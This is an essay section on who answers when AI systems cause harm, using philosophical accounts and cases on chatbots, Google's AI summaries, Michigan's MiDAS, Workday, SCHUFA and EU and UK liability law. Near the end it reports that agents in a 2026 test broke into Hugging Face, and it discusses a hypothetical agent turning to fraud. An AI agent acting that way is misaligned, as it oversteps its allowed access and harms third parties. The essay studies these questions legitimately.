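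This improves on the example of the driver with epilepsy, because it explains why a careful driver whose tyre bursts is not to blame. It also gives sensible results for the loan. The refusal is attributable to the lender even if nobody there could have predicted it. Whether the lender is to blame depends on whether a 4% default target justified judging people by a formula the lender had never examined. Using the formula unexamined is hard to defend when the lender could have asked what counted as time out of work.

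Matthias could reply that the exception assumes what Porter needs to prove. When a manager delegates to a human assistant who unexpectedly steals from a client, we normally blame the assistant, even if the manager has to repay the money. A machine cannot be blamed as the assistant can, but that alone does not show that the manager should be blamed instead. Porter's argument is therefore stronger on who must answer for the harm than on who is to blame.

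Porter does not hold the goal-setter alone responsible either. The decision to delegate has several levels, and the harm traces both to the people who use the system and to those who designed, constrained and approved it for that purpose. Delegation is a reason to hold the lender responsible too, but it does not excuse the vendor.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke single out the user as the responsible party. They argue that the right to act freely in a society comes with a duty to respect the same right in others, so only those who can take on the duty can have the right. A machine cannot take on the duty, so it may act only under a right that its user lends it, and the user accepts responsibility for its actions before it starts.

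They reject the simpler argument that users are responsible because they knew something might go wrong. They point out that a traveller who knows muggings happen is not responsible for being mugged. This comparison is weak, because the traveller risks their own safety while the lender risks the applicant's interests. Their better example is an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average but is still responsible for a wrong they commit. Likewise, the lender cannot excuse this refusal by showing that the score is wrong less often than its loan officers were.

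### Employee or contractor?

Courts have long had to decide who pays when one person sets a goal and another chooses how to reach it. Under vicarious liability, employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines an employee for this purpose as an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, "the manner and means" of the work. A business that hires an independent contractor asks only for a result, and is usually not liable for the contractor's wrongs.

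If a bank's own driver carelessly hits a cyclist while delivering documents, the bank has to pay. If the bank instead hires a removal firm to move its furniture across town by Friday, and the firm's driver hits the cyclist, the firm has to pay. The firm chose the driver, the lorry and the route, and it can insure against accidents.

The legal test for whether a worker is an employee or a contractor is whether the employer has the right to control the work, even if it never uses that right. By this test, an AI system looks more like an employee. A lender can restrict what an agent reads, require approval for each refusal, and switch it off, and few employers have that much power over their staff. The system does resemble a contractor when the lender asks only for a result, such as keeping defaults under 4%. But if that were enough to make it a contractor, the lender could reduce its liability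 by giving vaguer instructions. A lender that buys a secret formula has much less control over the means, though it can still refuse to use the score.

Neither comparison fits completely. The contractor rule moves liability to another business that can pay. Software has no money and is not a legal person, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal panel, also holds, so only the vendor could be the contractor. The employee rule normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software cannot be careless in the legal sense. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, and compares them with human writers whom a company hires. The proposal is reasonable, but the comparison would support it less if the writers were independent contractors.

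The contractor rule has exceptions. A business may be liable for choosing an incompetent contractor, and some duties are non-delegable, which means that a party who hires a contractor remains liable if the contractor does the work carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty because she was a child in the school's care, she had no control over how it carried out its duties, and it had handed over part of the job it had undertaken to do for her.

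An adult applying for a loan is not in the lender's care in this sense, so the applicant probably could not rely on *Woodland*. Still, the case shows that a court can hold the goal-setter liable for means that someone else chose when the relationship with the victim justifies it. Legislators could create a similar duty for automated decisions about credit or jobs.

### Two chatbots

So far, courts have mostly avoided the comparison with employees and contractors by treating a system's output as the company's own conduct.

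Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after the trip. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated the policy correctly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal still found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

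Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal summarized this argument, in its own words, as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". It answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

The decision is a weak precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision "low-level" and its analysis rather superficial. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but it did not examine what the airline had done to test the chatbot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a developer should share the liability.

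A German court did have to consider a developer's role. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had a chatbot on its website that described its two managing directors, the television doctors "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, although they had never completed specialist training. The company said that a contractor had developed, configured and trained the chatbot, using only website text that contained no such claim. It also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell what had caused the answers.

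The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments in May 2026, in a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation. It held that the chatbot was a technical means the company used to talk to customers, not a third party. The court's main evidence that the company controlled the chatbot was how easily the company had fixed the problem. After the complaint, the company had the chatbot reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist.

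The court added that the company would have lost even under a test of reasonable care. Patients considering cosmetic surgery would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications, so the company or its contractor should have expected the chatbot to answer such questions wrongly. German unfair-competition law also holds a business responsible for violations by those it engages, so a business cannot avoid liability in such cases by blaming a contractor. The court did not decide what would happen if a user had provoked a false answer with a leading question.

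This ruling is the best legal support for the goal-setter view, because one party used the system and another had reportedly built it. But the court ordered the company only to stop making the claims and to pay €260 in costs, so it did not have to decide who should compensate an injured patient. It also allowed a further appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on their websites. That seems right for false advertising but less certain for a loan refusal, where the applicant's complaint is about how the lender made its decision.

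### Google's AI summaries

In June 2026, the press reported on a German ruling against Google dated 28 May. In January, someone had searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI summary above the results began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps. It cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

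The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction against most of the claims. German law normally requires search engines that merely link to other people's pages to act only once they know of an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not apply, because Google's AI summary made statements that none of the linked pages contained. It treated the statements as Google's own because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone had influence over its algorithms. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who makes it.

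Part of the court's reasoning concerns responsibility gaps. The court said the publisher could be left without adequate protection if Google had to act only on obvious violations, because the publisher could not sue the websites that Google's system had drawn on. Those websites had never made the accusation. The court also considered whether Google should have to check a summary only after a complaint. It did not need to decide, because the publisher had complained and Google had not compared the summary with its sources.

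The court gave Google's right to free expression less protection because the opinion came from an algorithm and was not anyone's conviction. Google therefore had to answer for an accusation that nobody there had meant to make. That is possible because German law lets people stop an interference with their rights without proving fault, so the ruling does not show that Google was to blame.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) groups the Munich ruling with those in Hamm, Frankfurt and Hamburg, and concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns" the system's output. The Munich ruling does not go that far, because Google both built and deployed the system, and the court relied on Google's influence over the algorithms. A shop that licenses a chatbot from Google has no such influence and would have to rely on the facts of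 its own case, as Aesthetify did.

Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The company said it designs its summaries to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). That defence does not fit the court's finding that no linked page connected the publisher with the companies named in the summary.

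### Michigan's fraud system

In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to operate without human oversight. MiDAS wrongly accused at least 20,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Bridge Michigan puts the number at 40,000. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

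Open Minds reports that in February 2016 the state auditor found a 92% error rate, because only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. This figure could overstate the problem, since people who appeal may be more likely to be innocent than those who do not. However, a state review of automated fraud findings, which Michigan Public (2016) covered that December, found that 93% were wrong. Both figures are shares of the fraud findings, not of all the claims MiDAS handled.

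The agency fits the goal-setter view well. It wanted to catch fraud, it let software make findings that staff did not check, and it could have stopped at any time in those 22 months. It was also at fault in ways that had little to do with the algorithm. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. With better software, the agency would have accused fewer people, but it would still have owed each of them notice and a chance to reply.

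The courts largely agreed that the agency had to answer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. The state settled the class action that autumn, seven years after the automated findings stopped. It agreed to pay $20 million, which would be $500 each if divided equally among 40,000 people.

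Claimants also sued companies that had helped build and run the system, in the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. In 2018 a district judge let a due process claim against the companies go forward, and another judge later let a discrimination claim proceed against a vendor in *Mobley v. Workday*. The early ruling in *Cahoo* shows that a claim against the agency need not rule out one against its vendors, though it did not establish that the companies were liable.

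### Blame and the nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", objects to holding users responsible. She argues that blaming the nearest human operator, who often had little control, protects the automated system and the company behind it.

The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is an example. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor safety assessments and for failing to supervise its drivers. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

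If "whoever uses the system" means whoever is at the controls, Elish's objection succeeds. In the loan case, the blame would fall on the officer who signed the letter. Defenders of the view can reply that the duty belongs to the organisation, because it chose the system, decided how many files an officer must sign in an hour, and collects the profit. The chatbot rulings take this approach. The tribunal ordered Air Canada, not the employee who looked after its website, to pay, and the Hamm injunction binds Aesthetify as a company. An operator can still be at fault, as the Uber driver was, but the company still has its own duty.

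The reply works less well for someone who uses an AI agent at home. In Krook's example of a pyramid scheme, the user set the goal, deployed the system and was its nearest operator, and there is no employer to take over the duty. If the user alone answers, a private individual takes the blame for methods they never chose, while the developer, who knows far more about how such agents fail, is protected.

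## The view that whoever builds the means answers

The obvious alternative is to hold the developer responsible. In the loan case, the vendor decided to count parental leave as time out of work, and only the vendor can inspect the formula, test it on invented applicants, and change it. If the vendor removed the penalty for parental leave, applicants to every lender that buys the score would benefit at once. A lender acting alone would have to notice a pattern in its own refusals, guess the cause without seeing the formula, and persuade the vendor to act.

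The vendor can also spread the cost of harm. Suppose lenders use the score on 500,000 applications a year, and the penalty on leave causes 1,000 unjustified refusals, each of which costs the applicant €2,000 in more expensive credit elsewhere. Without compensation, those applicants bear the whole loss. If the vendor has to compensate them, it can cover the bill by adding €4 to the price of each score, and it has a reason to fix the formula because doing so would save it €2 million a year.

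Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made the same argument about a soft drink bottler in 1944. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.*, a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and she could not show what the bottler had done wrong. The majority let the jury infer carelessness. Traynor thought the bottler should pay even if it had been careful, because a manufacturer can guard against hazards that its customers cannot, and can insure against the rest and pass on the cost in its prices. American courts began to adopt strict liability for defective products in the 1960s.

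The vendor's advantage over lenders has limits, though. The vendor can test the formula on invented applicants, but lenders hold the records of whom they refused and who repaid. And if the vendor always pays, lenders have less reason to choose their cut-offs carefully.

### Responsibility without blame

These practical reasons for making developers pay do not show that developers owe victims anything morally, especially if nobody at the company could have foreseen the harm. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that people may not be to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that its developers are still morally obliged to take responsibility for it.

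Goetze compares developers with parents. If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up, even though they did not pour the gravy. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem to have misunderstood what being a parent involves.

Goetze argues that parents are "morally entangled" with their children. Parents' past choices have shaped how the child behaves, so nobody can say exactly where their agency ends and the child's begins. Developers are entangled with their systems for a similar reason. Even when a system learns its own rules, people chose the training data and the reward and decided when the training was finished. Developers' professional role adds to the entanglement, because they are usually in the best position to anticipate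 harm and correct the system afterwards.

Taking responsibility, in this sense, means doing much of what a guilty person would have to do. The vendor's developers might apologise to the applicant, explain how leave came to count against parents, offer compensation and correct the formula. Goetze thinks strict liability addresses the wrong problem, because a court can order a company to pay without settling how anyone should judge it morally or what else it owes.

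Goetze's account explains well why a developer who shrugs off an unforeseeable accident seems to be doing something wrong. It is less useful for deciding whether the vendor or the lender is responsible, because Goetze says that the people who deploy a system are entangled with it too, so only their professional role sets developers apart.

Goetze also holds that the obligation is stronger the more central the connection is to a person's identity. An engineer devoted to the job would then owe the applicant more than a colleague who works only for the pay, although both worked on the same formula. An engineer who has left the vendor can apologise but can no longer change anything. Most of these duties fit the vendor better, since it still controls the score and has the money.

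### Strict liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), applies something close to Traynor's rule to software. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026.

Liability arises when a product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and the effect of any learning it does after the sale. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A company that sells another firm's software under its own name counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that substantially modifies a product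 outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

In Porter's example, the care-home robot wrenched Tom's shoulders for no discernible reason, so Tom would struggle to prove what was wrong with it. Under the directive, he first has to present enough evidence to make his claim plausible. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records and logs, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and it can take steps to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if Tom shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused his injury.

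The records might be too technical to settle the matter. If Tom still finds it excessively difficult to prove his case but shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume whichever of the two he cannot prove, or both. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Tom's claim could still fail, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence suits the unpredictable machines Matthias had in mind, so the responsibility gap could reopen in the cases that worry philosophers most. But the care home's contribution to the harm would not reduce what the manufacturer owes Tom, although national law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money afterwards. The manufacturer also cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale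 if the cause was software, or a missing safety update, within its control.

The directive would not help the loan applicant. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, or loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. An injured person can recover lost earnings, but someone who has lost only money cannot claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with a warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase on 13 October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will have to bear any losses themselves.

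### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered more kinds of loss. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, which under the AI Act include most credit scoring. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The loan applicant might have used the disclosure rule to obtain the vendor's test results.

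The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law. It also reports that the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal again in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said AI companies should be liable in the same way as the maker of an exploding phone charger, and wanted a new act to cover testing and development as well.

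Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, had said much the same about autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin that month.

That reply does not address who pays. The AI Act imposes duties on companies and lets regulators fine them, but it does not give injured people a claim for compensation. Opponents of a new law would do better to argue that national negligence law and the new product rules cover most cases.

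But the case that revived the dispute may fall outside the product rules. During a test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As a company, Hugging Face cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, and OpenAI could argue that it had not yet put the agents on the market. Hugging Face would have to rely on national law and, in most countries, prove fault. Van Sparrentak's demand that the rules cover testing addresses this problem.

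### Self-driving cars in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 identifies the responsible company before any accident. A car may drive itself on British roads only if the government has authorised it, and each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the government for how the car drives itself. This company is either the carmaker or the developer of the driving software, and the government must be satisfied that it is reputable, solvent and competent.

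The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" when the authorised self-driving feature is on and they are in a position to control the car but are not doing so. A user-in-charge generally commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the police cannot prosecute the user, but regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. Users remain responsible for matters other than the driving, such as insurance and children's seat belts.

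When the software makes a mistake, the company is not convicted of careless driving in the driver's place, but it and its senior managers can be prosecuted for giving false safety information or withholding it. Compensation falls under an earlier law, from 2018. The car's insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

The Act is the clearest attempt in these laws to avoid a moral crumple zone. But it would not have protected the safety driver in the Uber crash, because her car was a test vehicle that relied on her to watch the road. It also depends on conditions that lending does not meet. Parliament could require self-driving cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver because people broadly agree on what good driving is, but they agree much less about which loan applicants deserve credit. The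 approach has also had little time to be tested. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### A score that counts as a decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU decided *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a case very like the refused loan. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the result to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not reveal the weights, which it regarded as a trade secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

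The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The court held that calculating a score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

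The court refused to read the law as treating the lender, which set the goal, as the only decision-maker, because that would leave a gap. The lender would have to tell the applicant the logic behind the decision but would not normally have that information, while SCHUFA, which set the means, would have it but no duty to share it with the applicant.

Unusually, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the customer uses it. The same score is a decision if one bank refuses everyone below a cutoff, but may not be if another bank's staff weigh it against other evidence. SCHUFA therefore needs to know how its customers use its scores, and it can ask them or write conditions into its contracts. The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision.

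In the loan case, the lender refuses every applicant who scores below 50, so it draws strongly on the score. If the vendor calculates the scores itself, as SCHUFA did, the ruling would probably apply to the vendor. If the vendor only licenses the formula and the lender runs it on its own computers, the vendor may never handle the applicant's data, and the ruling may not apply. If the ruling does apply, the applicant gains rights under the GDPR, but an unfair score alone does not make the vendor liable. The applicant can claim compensation only if the vendor breaches the GDPR and the breach causes damage.

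### The vendor as the employer's agent

American law provides a more direct route in discrimination cases. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

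US employment discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. It makes no difference whether people or software carry it out. But Lin wrote that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

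Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that an employer who did not know could not be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable unless the vendor counted as an agent. She called this "the very gap" that agency liability exists to fill.

The order has limits. At that stage, Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not shown that Workday wanted the result, and knowing about it was not enough. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that an apparently neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. These claims do not require intent, so they suit cases in which a vendor built a method that caused unintended harm.

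The plaintiffs have won most of the preliminary rulings since then. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim about age because she thought common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged them, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin rejected the argument that Workday could be liable under that law only if its customers were, because a vendor is directly liable for its own part in the hiring.

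Workday could still defeat the age claims on appeal. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

In late 2026, the parties are disputing whether applicants can sue Workday as a group. The applicants asked the court on 14 September to certify the case as a class action, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools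 discriminated against anyone.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says it is a software supplier and made none of the disputed hiring decisions. It argues that because each employer switches on and configures the tools, a court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

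That comparison proves little by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received over 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made about 27 million job offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. At that rate, most applications to any employer would end in rejection or no reply. The argument about configuration is stronger, because if employers' settings largely determine who gets through, the employers chose much of the means as well as the goal.

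The case also exposes a weakness in the argument that developers should answer because they can test their systems. Workday has bias-testing data, but the plaintiffs cannot see it because a judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it, according to Law360. A developer's tests may prevent harm, but they do not help victims prove their case if the results stay secret.

### Systems that can do almost anything

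A company that sells credit scores knows that lenders will use them to refuse loans, but a company that sells a general-purpose language model does not know whether its next customer wants a poem, a ranking of job applicants or help with a pyramid scheme. If the developer must answer for all of these, it seems to be responsible for goals it never knew about, which conflicts with the knowledge condition. Judge Lin's remarks about spreadsheets support this objection, since the maker of a general tool has not taken on the job of hiring for anyone.

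A language model is harder to classify than a spreadsheet. An employer can paste in 200 applications and ask for the best ten, and the model will take part in the decision much as Mobley says Workday's tools did. Lin's test is based on the function the employer delegates, which suggests that the developer could be an agent. But the developer never offered to screen applicants and may not know the model is being used this way. Lin's order did not have to address that situation.

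Defenders of the view reply that a developer does not need to know each user's goal. It can restrict uses, for example by forbidding customers to screen job applicants without first testing for bias, or by training the model to refuse certain requests. It can also document what it has tested and where the model tends to fail, monitor how people use the model, and close accounts or change the model when it finds a problem. The Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach, based on reasonably foreseeable use. By now, any large developer can foresee that some employers will use its model to sort applications.

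Some of these measures work better than others. A ban in the terms of service changes little if nobody enforces it, and a developer should not be able to shed responsibility by publishing one. Documentation helps only the customers who read it. Monitoring intrudes on users' privacy and is possible only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once anyone can download the model, the developer cannot see what people do with it or take it back.

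It is therefore reasonable to expect more of a developer that keeps control of its model, but this gives developers a reason to give up control. One solution is to hold developers responsible for the decision to release a model, based on what they knew about it at the time. The Product Liability Directive does this only in part, because it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

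In Krook's pyramid scheme case, the user asked the agent to make a lot of money. Many other users will ask for the same thing, so the developer could have tested beforehand whether the agent would turn to fraud, even without knowing this user's plans. A developer can do much less about a user who hides a criminal goal behind a series of ordinary requests.

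## The view that everyone who contributed shares responsibility

The refusal required both the vendor's penalty for parental leave and the lender's cut-off. On a third view, the vendor and the lender are both responsible, along with anyone else who contributed. This view avoids choosing between them, but its defenders must explain what each contributor owes and who pays if one of them can't.

### Many hands

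In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, lists the four levels at which she found the problem. Companies develop software without any one person making all the decisions. Separate teams build separate parts, often with code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. If the software runs a machine, the hardware may also be at fault.

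Machine learning involves still more people. At the vendor, one team might decide what counts as a default, another collect the records, a third train dozens of candidate models and pick the most accurate, and a fourth monitor how the chosen model performs. The records can introduce bias, and the third team's choice of model can increase it. Many developers also start from a model that another company trained for general use, which is itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues think that company may be partly to blame if it never said what its model was suitable for.

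They regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that engineers can work on. But even a complete list of contributors would not settle what each owes the applicant.

### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, published in 2024, argues that harm caused by AI leaves us with an abundance of responsible people, not a gap. By responsibility he means answerability. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they meet two conditions:

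- They caused the harm or contributed to it.
- They already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener calls this answerability strict because it does not require fault. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through sheer bad luck. Because the driver caused the death and all drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, the parents can demand an answer, even if it is only that the driver took every care and could not have stopped in time. A driver who called it bad luck and walked away would wrong them again. Unlike strict liability, strict answerability does not oblige a careful driver to pay.

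The argument rests on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I promise to take my children to the beach and can't, my reason for taking them remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or apologising. Kiener thinks that for the lorry driver, the next best thing includes answering to the parents. He offers this as the best explanation of how we judge such cases and does not claim to have proved it.

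Kiener then applies the account to a car with two contributors. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. The refused loan has the same structure. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. He follows Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie, in which every extra person leaves less for the others. If he is right, Tibebu and Shemtaga's impossibility theorem does not apply to answerability, because the theorem assumes that everyone's shares add up to 1.

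Someone whose contribution never took effect is not answerable. Suppose the lender had a second rule, to refuse anyone with a year's gap in employment, but refused the applicant because of the score before applying that rule. Whoever wrote the second rule would not be answerable for this refusal, even though the rule is no better than the formula.

Kiener accepts that some contributors may have a stronger obligation to answer than others, but he gives no way to measure how strong each obligation is, and who contributed more depends on the theory of causation. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol contributed less than she would have if her software alone had been enough to crash the car. She contributed more if causing something means making a difference to whether it happens, because without her software there would have been no crash.

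Abundance leads to a dilemma, because nobody can in practice hold every contributor answerable, but singling out a few seems arbitrary and unjust. The dilemma is harder when someone has to pay, but it seems less serious for answerability than Kiener suggests. Asking one party to explain first does not punish it, and Kiener allows people to start with whoever is most responsible. Companies can also answer for their staff, so the applicant would write to the lender and the vendor, not to 40 engineers.

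The second condition also needs a limit. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI has a general obligation to guard against its usual risks. A volunteer whose free statistics library the vendor used contributed to the refusal, but it is hard to believe that they owe the applicant an explanation. How many people share responsibility depends heavily on how widely we draw this obligation.

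Kiener had also argued earlier that suitably placed people could make themselves responsible for harm done by autonomous weapons just by declaring that they were. David Enoch had defended a similar power to take responsibility. Critics objected that nobody can create responsibility by announcing it. Kiener now replies that the person was answerable all along, and that by volunteering they give others permission to single them out. A lender could do this by promising in its terms to answer for every refusal, whoever built the score. But this depends on somebody volunteering, and a company that expects claims has little reason to.

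### Responsibility for the wider system

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that responsibility also includes a task people share before anything goes wrong. She takes the idea partly from the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people able to reason with one another are jointly responsible for noticing problems, discussing them, and making sure somebody has the job of solving them.

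Her other source is Iris Marion Young's work on sweatshops, where each party has an excuse. The shopper can say she knew nothing, the manager that he followed orders, and the factory owner that paying more would have bankrupted him. Young argued that everyone whose actions help keep such an arrangement going shares a responsibility to change it, in proportion to their power and position. That includes the workers, who know the conditions best and have the most reason to act. Buddeberg sees a close parallel with people who label training data in East Africa and South-East Asia, often on very short contracts and for very low pay.

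This account highlights problems that resolving a dispute between one lender and one vendor would not fix. If credit records generally do not distinguish parental leave from unemployment, correcting one formula will not help people who apply elsewhere. Lenders, regulators and parents' groups could together get the records changed, even if none of them is to blame for the current ones.

This kind of shared responsibility does not help an applicant who has already lost money. It extends even to victims, so a court cannot use it to decide who should pay. Buddeberg and Young both mean it to supplement liability, so this is not an objection to their view, but the law still needs a narrower way to share responsibility.

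### Purposes and means in data protection law

The GDPR assigns duties according to who sets the goal and who sets the means. A "controller" is whoever determines the "purposes and means" of processing personal data, alone or jointly with others. A "processor" handles data on a controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, allows processors to decide only non-essential means, such as which software to run or the details of security. The controller must decide the essential ones, including which data to use, whom the data concern, how long to process them, and who may see them. A processor that decides the purposes and means itself becomes a controller for that processing.

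By this test, a vendor looks like more than a processor if it calculates the scores itself and chose to base them on income and months out of work. The weight of 1.5 is harder to classify, because the Board's examples of essential means are about the data, not what a formula does with them.

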